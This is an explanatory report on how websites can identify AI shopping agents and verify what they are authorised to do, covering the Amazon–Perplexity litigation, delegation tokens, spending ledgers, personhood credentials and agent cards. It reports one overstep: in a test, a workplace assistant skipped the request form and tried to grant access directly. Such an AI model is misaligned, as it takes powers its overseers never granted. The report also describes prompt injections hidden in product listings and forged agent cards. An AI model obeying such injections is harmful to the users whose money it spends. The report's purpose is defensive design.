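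The court did not decide whether an agent must declare itself. It wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open claims based on contract and tort (civil wrongs such as trespass). In a footnote, the court added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms require agents to identify themselves, and the decision does not change that requirement. The court was also judging Amazon's chances on an early record and did not issue a final verdict.

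The ruling has an odd consequence for customers. If the assistant is the user's tool, the user breaks Amazon's terms when the assistant shops without identifying itself. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments added to McCarthy's article where the decision leaves users legally. They accepted the terms, but Perplexity decides what string Comet sends. Under the tool argument, the duty to disclose falls on users, who have no practical way to carry it out except by giving up the assistant.

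Amazon asked the court to rehear the case and lost again on 10 September. Eleven days later it filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. On 1 December, a judge cut parts of the complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). That decision would fit the appeal ruling if the assistant reaches Amazon by a different path on those devices. The judge has not decided whether those claims are true.

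### Amazon's reasons for wanting to know

Amazon lost on the meaning of one word, but its reasons for wanting to identify agents are considerably better than that result suggests. Its basic complaint was that it could not tell Comet's activity from a human customer's.

Account security is the most serious problem. A shop protects its customers partly by watching for behaviour that doesn't look like theirs, such as a burst of very fast clicks followed by an order to a new address. An honest agent may behave this way too. A shop that cannot recognise such agents must either allow this behaviour, which helps thieves who use software, or block it, which locks out genuine customers. Amazon also pointed to security flaws in Comet. For example, a seller could hide a prompt injection in a product listing. In its request for a rehearing, which MLex (2026) summarises, Amazon argued that site owners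 are entitled to guard against such rogue actions and are best placed to do so.

Fraud control has a similar problem. Suppose a customer calls about a $900 coffee machine that she says she never ordered. A thief may have used her password, she may be lying, or her assistant may have misunderstood her, and the shop's records are the same in all three cases. The shop should lock the account in the first case, refuse a refund in the second, and perhaps take the machine back and complain to the assistant's operator in the third.

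Advertising earned Amazon roughly $68.6 billion in 2025. Advertisers pay to reach people, so Amazon needs to exclude page views by software when it counts who saw an advertisement. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon argued in its complaint that it had to build new detection systems to filter out Comet's traffic. Perplexity could have spared Amazon much of that work by adding a few words to each request to identify Comet.

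Amazon also has a fair analogy. When it blocked Meta's assistant Muse in September 2026, its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that applications that buy from other businesses for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. Those services also act for the customer, and restaurants and airlines know when they are dealing with one. The comparison is imperfect because Comet works through the customer's own account, but it shows that an agent can act for a customer and be open about it.

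Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising and its own shopping tools. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon was developing its own assistant, Rufus, and a feature called "Buy For Me" at the time of the suit. The motive is plausible, since people who shop through an outside agent see fewer advertisements. That would help explain why Amazon excludes agents, but much less why it wants to know when one is present. A law could require agents to identify themselves and still limit a shop's freedom to turn them away. Amazon's terms demand both identification and the right to exclude agents, and Perplexity resisted both.

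### How far the comparison with a browser goes

Taken literally, the comparison would not justify an agent's failure to identify itself, because a browser's user-agent string normally names the browser. But the string does not reveal which features the customer is using, so Amazon was asking for more than browsers usually give. Whether an assistant differs enough from features such as autofill to justify the extra information depends on how the agent works.

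Autofill enters what the user has saved, whereas Comet's assistant may have to choose among 40 kettles, using computation on Perplexity's servers. Amazon argued in December 2025 that the agent exists on Perplexity's system and itself sends and receives the traffic, even if that traffic passes through the customer's computer. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, at least for this statute, and treated the path of the traffic as decisive.

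That is a sensible test for a law against breaking into computers, but a poor test of what a shop needs to know. Two agents could run on the same model, receive the same request and fill the same basket, one through the customer's laptop and the other from a data centre. Only the first would clearly benefit from the ruling, because the court left open what happens when an operator's servers contact the site directly. The clinic's agent also connects from a data centre, so its operator could not count on the ruling. The law firm Wilson Sonsini already advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' sites. An operator could follow that advice and still make all of the agent's choices on its own servers.

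A proposed class action filed on 27 November 2026 raises a further doubt about whether Comet serves only its user. The plaintiffs allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of each page they visited, even when they had switched off access to their browsing history and had not opened the assistant. No court has ruled on this, and according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, Perplexity had not filed a response by 30 November.

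In court, Perplexity attributed any intent to enter Amazon's protected pages to the user, because the assistant acted at her direction. This argument is persuasive when she has just asked for a kettle and is watching the screen, but less so if she told the assistant last month to buy coffee whenever the price drops. She is still responsible for that instruction, but the shop no longer has a person reading the page, as it normally does when a customer uses a browser.

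Many safeguards depend on that reader. Before a large order or a change of address, the supplier's portal might display "Are you sure?" so that the clinic's employee looks again. An agent can click "yes" while she is at lunch, and the portal will record a confirmation that no human gave. The missing check is more serious with prompt injection, which can lead an agent to place an order that nobody requested. Under the tool argument, that order would be attributed to a user who neither wanted it nor saw it happen.

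The court did not have to consider this situation. It described an assistant that "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs direction from its user. It noted that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent.

A browser maker may have millions of users, but each of them decides what to buy. When one operator's agents act for thousands of users, they tend to make the same kinds of choices for everyone because they share a model and instructions. If the operator releases a faulty update, agents at a hundred clinics might each order 400 boxes of gloves on the same morning. The supplier could trace the orders to the clinics' logins, which would make the clinics look careless, but could not trace them to the operator that caused the problem.

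Goldman compares the Perplexity case to *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which ticket brokers used RMG's software to buy scarce tickets. He calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through internet addresses associated with it so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of the requests. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether, under the reasoning in the Perplexity case, Ticketmaster would have had claims only against the brokers. He suggests that the Perplexity decision invites courts to examine what a software provider does to help its users, and that a provider could cross some "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor.

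A supplier with a hundred strange orders can't wait for courts to find that line. It needs to know quickly that the orders have a common source. When the cause is an honest operator's mistake, a user-agent string naming the software company would usually be enough, and it would reveal nothing more about the clinics.

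## The case for showing who authorised the act

The argument for showing who authorised an act is that a counterparty needs proof of authority more than it needs the agent's name. If a supplier receives a hundred strange orders at once from clinics' agents, it can use the software company's name to find out whom to call, but not to decide whether to ship any of them. Even a reputable company's agent can place an order that its clinic never allowed, while an order from an unknown agent may have its clinic's full approval.

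In business, people often check who authorised an act. If a courier comes to collect someone else's passport, the clerk asks for a signed letter from the passport's owner and cares little who employs the courier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a digital version of that letter. It builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many buttons that let people log in to one site with an account from another. OpenID Connect adds an ID token, which carries information about the person who has logged in, and the paper proposes extending this idea to agents. A user with several agents could also set the rules for all of them in one place.

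Designers of payment systems for agents have taken a similar view. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, relies on mandates, signed statements of what the user has agreed to buy.

Most of this technology is old. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) notes that internet standards groups have worked on delegation and accountability for decades, and that agents mainly bring back the unsolved problems at greater speed and scale. The clinic's $500 limit raises several of these problems.

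### Three access routes and what the supplier sees

The clinic's agent currently uses an employee's login, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls impersonation. Darinor (2026) points out in the blog post *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* that a hijacked agent could export a company's customer list and leave only the employee's name in the security logs.

Developers may let an agent replay its user's token, or give it a broad key that never changes, partly because OAuth suits agents badly. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth assumes that a user is present to give consent and that access is delegated in a single step, from one program to one service. Neither assumption holds for an agent that works overnight and hands tasks to other agents.

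The supplier could instead give the agent its own account. The supplier's records would then show which agent placed the order, and it could stop the agent from changing addresses without restricting the employee. But it still wouldn't know who asked for the order. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, which reports the arguments of a company that sells digital credentials, gives the example of a traveller called Sarah whose household assistant redeems 120,000 of her airline miles overnight. If the assistant has its own key, the airline can tell that the assistant redeemed the miles, but not whether Sarah, her husband or an intruder told it to. If the assistant uses the same key everywhere, businesses can also track where the family travels.

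Separate accounts become awkward when agents create other agents. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a group that develops identity standards, illustrates the problem using people. If Alice shares a file with Bob, who works on another machine, Bob needs an account on Alice's machine. If Bob then wants to pass his access on to Carol, who works on a third machine, Alice's machine has to be able to recognise Carol too. People keep their accounts for years, but a sub-agent might exist for four minutes, and few suppliers will want to open an account for it.

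The remaining route is a token that names both the agent and the person it acts for. The IETF published a standard for this, called OAuth token exchange, in January 2020. At the supplier's portal it could work like this:

1. The clinic's employee logs in and approves the agent. The agent receives a token that stands for her.
2. The agent sends this token to the portal's authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, together with a credential of its own.
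3. The server checks whether this agent may act for her. If so, it issues a new token with her identifier in a field called "sub" (for subject) and the agent's in a field called "act" (for actor). The new token can allow less than hers did.
4. The agent presents the new token with each order. The portal checks the server's signature, the expiry date and the scope, and records both names.

| Access route | What the supplier's records hold | What the supplier still cannot tell |
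|---|---|---|
| The employee's login | Her name and her permissions | That software placed the order |
| The agent's own account | The agent's name and its own permissions | Who asked for the order |
| A token naming both | Her name, the agent's name, the scope and the expiry date | Whether she may commit the clinic's money, and whether she wanted this particular order |

The third row is clearly the best, but the standard also permits a token that leaves out the agent, so the supplier would have to insist on the fuller form.

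### What a grant has to contain

A token scope is often a short label such as "orders", which can't express the clinic's $500 limit. A related standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request a specific action on a specific resource. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives the example of permission to view a single dashboard. For the clinic, the request could specify orders of dental supplies up to $500, for delivery to the address on file, until Friday.

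Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, has a longer list. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, she said in November 2026 that every grant should record:

- the principal;
- the person who made the grant;
- the agent or person who will act on it;
- the permitted acts and their limits;
- whether the actor may act alone or only jointly with others;
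- the period of validity and the current status;
- whether the actor may delegate further.

The principal and the person who makes the grant are separate entries because the clinic needs a person to sign for it. The supplier needs a reason to believe that this person is allowed to do so. The employee's login shows only that she works there, not that she may spend the clinic's money, let alone authorise software to spend it.

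Eichholtzer considered this problem for government services and rated existing systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Systems for confirming that a specific action lies within an agent's authority were still "to be built". Private suppliers may do better with their regular customers than with new ones, because they can ask the clinic once who may sign and keep the answer on file.

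A payment mandate narrows the grant to a purchase. When Google announced its protocol in September 2025, it distinguished two kinds of mandate. A cart mandate suits a user who is looking at the screen and can sign for a particular basket at a particular price. With an intent mandate, the user signs in advance to set the conditions under which an agent may buy later, such as buying coffee whenever the price drops. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provable Authority* that the protocol ties mandates to the contents of the transaction with a hash, which works like the digest of a signed web request. If a seller swaps the basket after the user has signed, the hash no longer matches.

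The intent mandate is riskier because the user signs it before the basket exists. An instruction to buy "good coffee under $30" leaves the agent to decide what counts as good, and a dishonest seller can try to influence that decision.

### Passing on part of a grant

Suppose the clinic's reordering agent creates a sub-agent to find gloves. If it passes on its own token, the sub-agent can spend the whole $500 on anything in the catalogue. Telling the sub-agent to spend less doesn't enforce a limit. *The Agent Access Model*, from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, explains that a prompt injection can override such an instruction, or the model may act unsafely by itself.

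In a delegation chain, each party that passes on authority signs a new grant and attaches it to the one it received. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes one such design, the Agent Identity Protocol. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block of a token, which contains the permitted actions, a budget, an expiry time and a limit on how many times the authority may be passed on. Each agent that delegates adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the recipient, states the purpose and narrows the permissions.

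Suppose that on Wednesday at 2 p.m. the clinic's agent passes on part of its authority:

| | Clinic's grant to the reordering agent | Agent's grant to the sub-agent | What applies to the sub-agent's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Order supplies | Order gloves | Order gloves |
| Limit | $500 | $120 | $120 |
| Expiry | Friday, 6 p.m. | Wednesday, 3 p.m. | Wednesday, 3 p.m. |
| Further delegation | One step | None | None |

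The sub-agent finds gloves for $110 and sends the order with both grants attached. The portal then makes the following checks:

1. It tests the signature on the $500 grant against the clinic's public key.
2. It reads which key the clinic gave authority to, and tests whether that key signed the $120 grant.
3. It compares the grants. Gloves are supplies, $120 is less than $500, 3 p.m. on Wednesday comes before Friday, and the clinic allowed one further step.
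4. It tests whether the key named in the $120 grant signed the order.
5. It compares the order with the narrowest limits.

The order passes. If the sub-agent had chosen gloves for $130, the first four checks would have succeeded and the last would have failed, even though the clinic's own limit is far higher. The portal would also refuse a $90 order at 3:05 p.m. A request to change the delivery address would fail at any time because neither grant covers addresses, although the employee's login would allow it.

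If the grants in a chain have limits L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ, the most the last agent can spend on one order is the smallest limit, min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ). The earliest expiry time applies, and the agent may perform only the actions that every grant allows. An agent can't raise its limit by writing a larger number into its own block, and in Prakash's protocol, a block that grants more than the one before it makes the whole token fail.

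In ordinary OAuth, the issuing server narrows tokens, so an agent has to go back to that server each time it wants to pass on a smaller grant. An agent that holds a chained token can narrow the grant without contacting anyone, and the portal can check the result with public keys alone. The sub-agent doesn't need an account because its public key can serve as its identifier, which suits agents that exist only for one task.

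The token exchange standard allows a token to list earlier actors inside one another, so Prakash goes too far in adding that token exchange leaves no record of the original authorisation. But the standard treats these earlier actors as background information, and the service bases its decision on the latest one. Darinor describes the result as "a delegation chain nobody enforces yet". *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, would close this gap by requiring services to check every step and reject any that grants more than the delegator had.

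The checks add little data and take little time. Prakash reports that each added block takes 340 to 380 bytes and that verifying a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. When he ran the protocol with several agents built on a Google model, it accounted for 0.086% of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attacks he tried, in six categories. Only the chained form caught the attacks in two of these categories, which involved delegating too many times and evading the audit record. Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks, so the result shows that the checks work as he intended, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop attacks he didn't think of.

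### Two valid grants that overspend together

A chain can also fail without an attacker. Suppose the reordering agent creates two sub-agents, one for gloves and one for masks, and gives each a grant of $300. Both grants are valid because each is below the $500 the clinic authorised. Each sub-agent then places a $290 order. The portal checks each order against its own chain and accepts both, so the clinic spends $580 in total.

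The rule that each grant must be no wider than the one before it compares a grant only with its parent, not with its siblings. If a parent grant has a $500 limit and ten sub-agents each receive the full amount, they could spend $5,000 between them while every order passed the check.

The reordering agent could avoid this by splitting the money into grants that add up to $500. But one sub-agent may then run short while the other holds money it doesn't need. The clinic would also have to rely on the agent's arithmetic and good behaviour, which it wanted a limit to avoid.

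The portal could add up the orders under each clinic grant instead. This helps if the clinic buys from only one supplier. If the masks come from another supplier, neither supplier sees both orders.

A running total also has to survive requests that arrive together. If the portal reads the total for the glove order, finds $0 spent, and reads it again for the mask order before recording the first, it will accept both. *Provable Authority*, written by executives of the identity company ChainIT, treats this as a problem for payment limits in general, including those on human staff. Its solution is to reserve the money before authorising any payment:

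1. An agent proposes an exact transaction, including the payee, the amount and the destination.
2. The system checks the agent's authority and asks a ledger to set aside the amount. The ledger handles competing requests one at a time.
3. If enough money remains, the ledger deducts it and the system issues a credential for that one transaction. The credential lasts seconds or minutes and works once.
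4. The payment service recomputes the digest of the transaction, compares it with the one on the credential, and uses up the credential as it pays.
5. If the payment does not go ahead, the ledger releases the money.

In the clinic's case, the glove agent's reservation reduces the remaining amount from $500 to $210. The mask agent then asks for $290 and is refused, however close together the two requests arrive. In an example from Blackburn and colleagues, an agent with $5,000 left for the month submits two $4,000 proposals at the same moment, and only one is accepted. That agent may not delegate further, but the ledger should work equally well for two sub-agents, as long as both have to draw on it.

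A lost message could also lead to a duplicate delivery of gloves. If the connection drops after the agent has submitted a payment, neither the agent's records nor the ledger may show whether the money moved. The protocol therefore requires the agent to look up the first attempt before trying again.

These protections have drawbacks. A portal can check a chain of grants without contacting anyone, but the ledger has to be available for every order, and someone has to run it. Every payment service the agent can use must also refuse orders without a reservation, or a sub-agent could bypass the ledger by accident. Blackburn and colleagues describe a product their company sells, and their paper contains a design and a scenario but no measurements. The argument for reserving first is still sound, because two simultaneous requests can together exceed a limit in any system that checks the limit before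 it records the spending.

A simpler arrangement is to set the limit on the wallet that the agents pay from. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets for agents, which the user fills by bank transfer. According to Fortune (2026), the user can set a spending limit and a list of permitted merchants. If the clinic's agents all paid from one wallet with a limit of $500, the limit would apply to their combined spending. The payments were not yet live when *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) described them. A wallet also limits only spending, so it would not restrict other acts, such as a change of address.

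### Proving that someone is accountable without naming them

The clinic has little reason to hide its identity from its own supplier, which needs to know where to send the bill. Other users have reason to stay anonymous. For example, someone might want an agent to read and post in a forum for people with an embarrassing illness. The people who run the forum only need to know that a real person will bear the consequences if the agent misbehaves.

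*Personhood Credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, set out an early solution. A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. It has two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder's activity must stay unlinkable, meaning that neither the issuer nor the services can connect what the holder does in one place with what they do in another. A typical design works as follows:

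1. The user's device creates a secret number and keeps it. It sends the issuer a public value computed from that secret.
2. The issuer confirms that the user is a person who has no credential yet, perhaps by checking an identity document in an office. It adds the public value to a list.
3. When the user visits the forum, the device proves that it holds a secret matching some entry on the list, without revealing which entry. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
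4. The device also computes a pseudonym from the secret and the forum's name. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at that forum and a different one elsewhere.

If the person's agent posts spam, the forum can ban the pseudonym without learning who the person is. The person can't come back under a new one, because the secret and the forum's name always produce the same pseudonym and the issuer won't provide a second secret. The paper lists verified delegation to AI assistants among the uses for such credentials.

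A person could get around the method by getting credentials from several issuers, if the forum accepts them all, or by buying one from someone who doesn't need it. A personhood credential also shows less than a grant does. It shows that some person exists, but gives the forum no evidence that this person told the agent to write this post.

The Trusted Agent Delegation framework, which Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity published in November 2026, applies similar ideas to personal agents that run on an operator's servers. Tools for Humanity makes World ID, a proof-of-human credential, so it has a commercial interest in sites asking for one. The framework's central rule, which Rijo (2026) quotes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, is that users and sites should keep the same responsibilities even when an agent comes between them.

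Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) introduces the framework, and Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells its main example, in which Ezra, a human assistant, runs errands for four clients. One client uses her to guess passwords at a bank. The bank sees only Ezra, so it can only ban her, and the other three clients lose their access too. An agent's operator may have thousands of users who could lose access in the same way.

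The framework therefore distinguishes four levels at which a site can ask an agent to identify its user. The last column lists what a determined user could probably do to get around a ban.

| Level | What the site receives about the user | What the site can block | How a banned user could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier | The whole agent | By switching to another agent |
| Session | An identifier for one session | That session | By starting a new session |
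| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | One user, across sessions | By opening another account |
| Unique | An identifier that persists everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | One person | By using someone else's identity |

A site would choose how much identification to require according to the risk. A supplier could let any agent read its catalogue without an identifier, ask for an account before giving out free samples, and require a unique identity for anaesthetic. This seems sensible, since most visits are low-risk and users would give up no privacy in making them.

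Suppose one customer of the software company has its agent claim free samples 50 times under different clinic names. At the account level, the supplier receives the same string, say "7f3a", with all 50 requests. It blocks "7f3a", which doesn't affect the other clinics, and reports it to the software company, which knows which customer the string stands for. Under the framework, an operator has to act against users whom sites report, much as email providers respond to reports of spam. The software company can warn the customer or close its account without telling the supplier who the customer is.

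Cloudflare already offers sites a limited tool of this kind, in early access. It flags logins and sign-ups by personal agents and lets a site block a hashed user ID, which is a fixed-length string computed from a user's identifier. If a site simply hashes email addresses, anyone with a list of addresses can identify users by hashing each address and looking for a match. To prevent this, the computation needs to include a secret.

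The account level hides the user from the site but not from the operator. A personhood credential can hide the user from everyone, which protects a whistleblower better but leaves a defrauded supplier with nobody to pursue. The unique level's effect on privacy would depend on how the identifier works. An identifier that is the same at every site would let sites combine what they know about a person, which the 2024 paper ruled out. If the credential produced a different pseudonym for each site, a site could still ban one person, but sites could not combine their records. Biometric Update mentions the privacy concern, but the framework is too new for anyone to say how implementers will resolve it. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity gave no timetable.

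Another approach would remove stable identifiers altogether. Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* describes plans for Private Access Control Tokens. A site with good reason to believe that someone is human would issue anonymous tokens, which the person's browser could present to other sites to show that a human is involved. The receiving site would learn even less than at the session level. It could slow a flood of requests by demanding a token for each one, but it would have no identifier to block if one person repeatedly misused the site.

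### Valid authority and bad behaviour

A valid grant, like any other credential, cannot guarantee how the agent will behave. The glove agent may have properly signed authority to spend $120 and still buy the wrong size, or pay $119 for a $60 box because of a prompt injection in the product listing, and every check at the portal would pass. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov raised the same concern at a 2026 conference about agents that present a valid passkey although nobody has verified what the user specifically intended.

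The objection is correct, but the main benefit remains. The article about the dashboard opens with a test of a workplace assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access directly, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. With a shared administrator account, the attempt could have succeeded. With a grant that covered only filing one request, it would have failed, whatever the assistant decided to do. Such a grant doesn't improve an agent's judgment, but it limits in advance the damage that poor judgment can do.

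Proponents add a human check for anything unusual. In the ChainIT design, an agent can pay small sums to approved vendors by itself, but an authorised person must approve a new payee, a changed destination or a larger amount. The approval applies to the digest of that exact transaction, so the payment stops if the bank account is later changed.

Since an agent can click through an ordinary confirmation page, approval should require something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint. Even then, people can approve things they shouldn't. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work at the US standards agency NIST, warns of "consent exhaustion", in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. Blackburn and colleagues concede that their protocol does not help if a fraudulent invoice deceives the person approving it.

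The supplier therefore learns how much the clinic has put at risk and whether the clinic agreed to that. To find out how often this agent orders 400 boxes instead of four, the supplier needs test results or a record of past orders, which a grant does not contain.

### When revocation arrives late

Suppose at 10:05 on Wednesday the clinic's manager discovers that an attacker controls the reordering agent, and withdraws the $500 grant. The signature on the grant is still mathematically valid, and the expiry date is still Friday. A portal that checks only those two things will keep accepting orders for two days.

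The portal therefore has to find out whether the clinic has withdrawn the grant. It can ask a live service each time, as Finland does with a system that lets online services check whether someone may act for another person or organisation. This gives the fastest answer, but the company running the service sees every transaction, can charge for each check and can bring business to a halt if it goes down. Alternatively, the portal can keep a signed copy of the current list of withdrawn grants and refresh it periodically. *Provable Authority* requires that

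current time − time of the copy ≤ the smaller of two limits,

where one limit depends on the risk of the transaction and the other on the organisation's own policy. If the portal made its copy at 10:00 and accepts copies up to 30 minutes old for small orders to a known address, the attacker has until 10:30. For a new address or a large sum, the protocol requires a live check.

Withdrawn authority is harder to detect when one agent passes it to another. The glove agent's grant may not appear on any list of withdrawn grants, because the manager withdrew only the clinic's grant to the reordering agent and may not know that the glove agent exists. The portal has to check every grant in the chain, since an order is not authorised if any of them has been withdrawn.

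Short-lived grants reduce the damage without any lookup. The glove agent's authority ends at 3 p.m. even if the manager notices nothing, and the proposed OpenID Connect extension recommends time limits for the same reason. A clinic that renewed its main grant every hour would gain similar protection, but a person or another program would have to approve the renewals.

None of these measures can recall a parcel that has already left or reverse a final payment, and Blackburn and colleagues say they do not promise instant revocation everywhere. The supplier can still choose how long it is willing to rely on information that may be out of date. It has good reason to accept a half-hour-old copy for gloves but insist on a live check for anaesthetic.

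## The case for outside evidence of what an agent can do

The clinic's $500 grant limits how much a careless agent can cost, but the supplier still doesn't know how careless the agent is. It could ask the software company, but the company would like to make its agent look good and may not know how careless it is. People who want outside evidence think an operator's description of its own agent deserves little weight until someone else confirms it.

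*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in banking. Customers, business partners and examiners who rely on a bank's agent have to depend on the bank's own judgment and description of it. Even the teams that deploy agents do not always measure everything their agents can reach.

### The agent card

One widely supported format for such a description is the agent card of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent hand work to another. Google published the protocol in April 2025, and an industry foundation now maintains it. In *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) dates the final text of the current version, 1.0, to 12 March 2026 and warns that almost every guide from 2025, including his own, is now wrong about the card's fields.

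Suppose the clinic also has an office agent, which notices that gloves are running low and looks for another agent to order them. The A2A Project's *agent discovery* page and Ghumare's guide describe roughly this procedure:

1. The office agent requests a file named agent-card.json from a fixed place on the software company's domain. It can also get the card from a catalogue.
2. It reads the skills on the card and decides whether the reordering agent suits the task.
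3. It goes down the card's list of connection methods, which the software company has put in order of preference, and uses the first one it supports.
4. It sends the order as a task and follows the task's status until the work is done or has failed.

A short card for the reordering agent could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Dental reordering agent",
  "description": "Finds and orders supplies for dental clinics",
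  "version": "3.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "agents.example:443", "protocolBinding": "GRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {"id": "reorder", "name": "Reorder supplies",
     "description": "Compares prices and orders gloves, masks and similar items",
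     "tags": ["dental", "purchasing"],
     "examples": ["Order four boxes of medium gloves"]}
  ]
}
```

The sample has every field that specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists as required, plus an optional example of a request. The operator's name is also optional. The "capabilities" field covers only protocol features, here whether the agent can send updates while it works. The "skills" field lists what the agent can do.

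Google Cloud's reference pages describe a skill as something the agent is "highly likely to succeed at", but the card has no field for how likely. The office agent can't learn from this card that the reordering agent sometimes orders 400 boxes instead of four. The card also omits the reordering agent's tools. If the agent works through a web browser, it can probably fill in any form on any site, although its card mentions only orders. The card doesn't list the powers the agent holds elsewhere either, such as the employee's login, which would let it change the delivery address.

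These omissions are mostly deliberate. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" as a guiding principle, under which agents cooperate without sharing their plans or how their tools work. Storyteq, a company whose agents publish cards, tells developers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or the choice of model. Companies can therefore easily connect their agents without exposing how they work. The software company could also switch models without changing the card, except perhaps for a version number that it chooses itself.

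The protocol doesn't define what a skill means either. A skill consists of names, tags and examples, so the office agent has to match tasks to agents using its own model or a table someone has written. Ghumare compares the examples to product copy, and an operator that wants more work has an incentive to write them that way.

### What a signature on the card proves

An attacker could copy the reordering agent's card and change only the address, so that the office agent sends its orders to a stranger. An attacker could also hide a prompt injection in a description that the office agent's model reads. Ghumare reports both attacks, citing work by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

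Version 1.0 sets out how to sign a card in a way that reveals tampering. The software company's program first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same card always produces the same string. It then signs the string. If anyone changes the address on the card afterwards, the office agent's check of the signature fails.

A valid signature on a card, as on a web request, shows only that whoever holds the key approved the text. The office agent, or the person who configured it, still has to decide whether the key belongs to a company worth dealing with. The software company could sign a card for an agent that gets one order in three wrong, and an attacker could sign a poisoned card with his own key.

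Many cards may be unsigned. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the manual for a toolkit for building agents, explains that signing a card and checking a signature are separate, optional steps. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, a page about a tool that audits websites, also accepts unsigned cards.

### What developers publish about their agents

Developers also describe their agents outside of cards. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues collected whatever public information they could find about 30 agents. They chose these from 95 candidates found with AI research tools. Each agent had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. It also had to be on public sale or otherwise available, easy to set up, usable for general tasks, and important enough to include, for instance because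 its developer was worth at least $1 billion.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 replied with substantive comments.

The first edition of the index, by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), found ample information on what agents could do and little on safety. The second edition used stricter criteria, so its figures don't show a trend, but the imbalance remained. Eight of its fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries in those fields for the 30 agents had no public information. Platforms that businesses use to build their own agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of these entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

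Measurements of capability were also scarcer than the advertising might suggest. The researchers found published results on capability benchmarks for nine agents. For 25, they found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and they could document outside testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Some of the other companies may have had tests done and kept the results private, but private results don't help a supplier decide whether to accept an order.

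Developers were not much more open about how their agents identify themselves to the sites they visit, and business platforms generally left it to their customers to tell people that they were dealing with an AI. Six agents, all on these platforms, supported the A2A protocol with its cards.

A developer's documentation may also not match what its software does. Perplexity had published the names its automated visitors use, but Staufer and colleagues note that Cloudflare had documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic names and got around sites' blocks. Discovering these crawlers required watching the traffic, because Perplexity's documentation did not mention them.

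### Test results from outsiders

The most direct outside evidence is a test. An outsider could give the clinic's reordering agent practice orders and report how many it handled correctly. The report would be evidence about one version of the agent under the test conditions. The supplier would have to trust the tester to be competent and not to favor a paying client.

It would also need to know how many orders the tester tried, because the same instruction can produce different results. Suppose the agent gets the quantity wrong once in every 50 orders. The chance that 20 practice orders contain no mistake is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. It would take about 150 orders to bring that chance below 5%. These figures assume that mistakes are independent. If the agent fails mainly on pages that list gloves by the case, a thousand test orders on other pages could reveal no mistakes.

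The tester also has to test the agent, not only its model, because the planning, tools and memory around the model could cause failures that a test of the model alone would miss. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for just four agents. HubSpot, a marketing software company, lets its customers build agents on OpenAI's models. It doesn't control how each customer sets up an agent, and the customer can't inspect the model. HubSpot names an outside firm that tried to break into its system, but the name adds little because HubSpot gives no methods or results.

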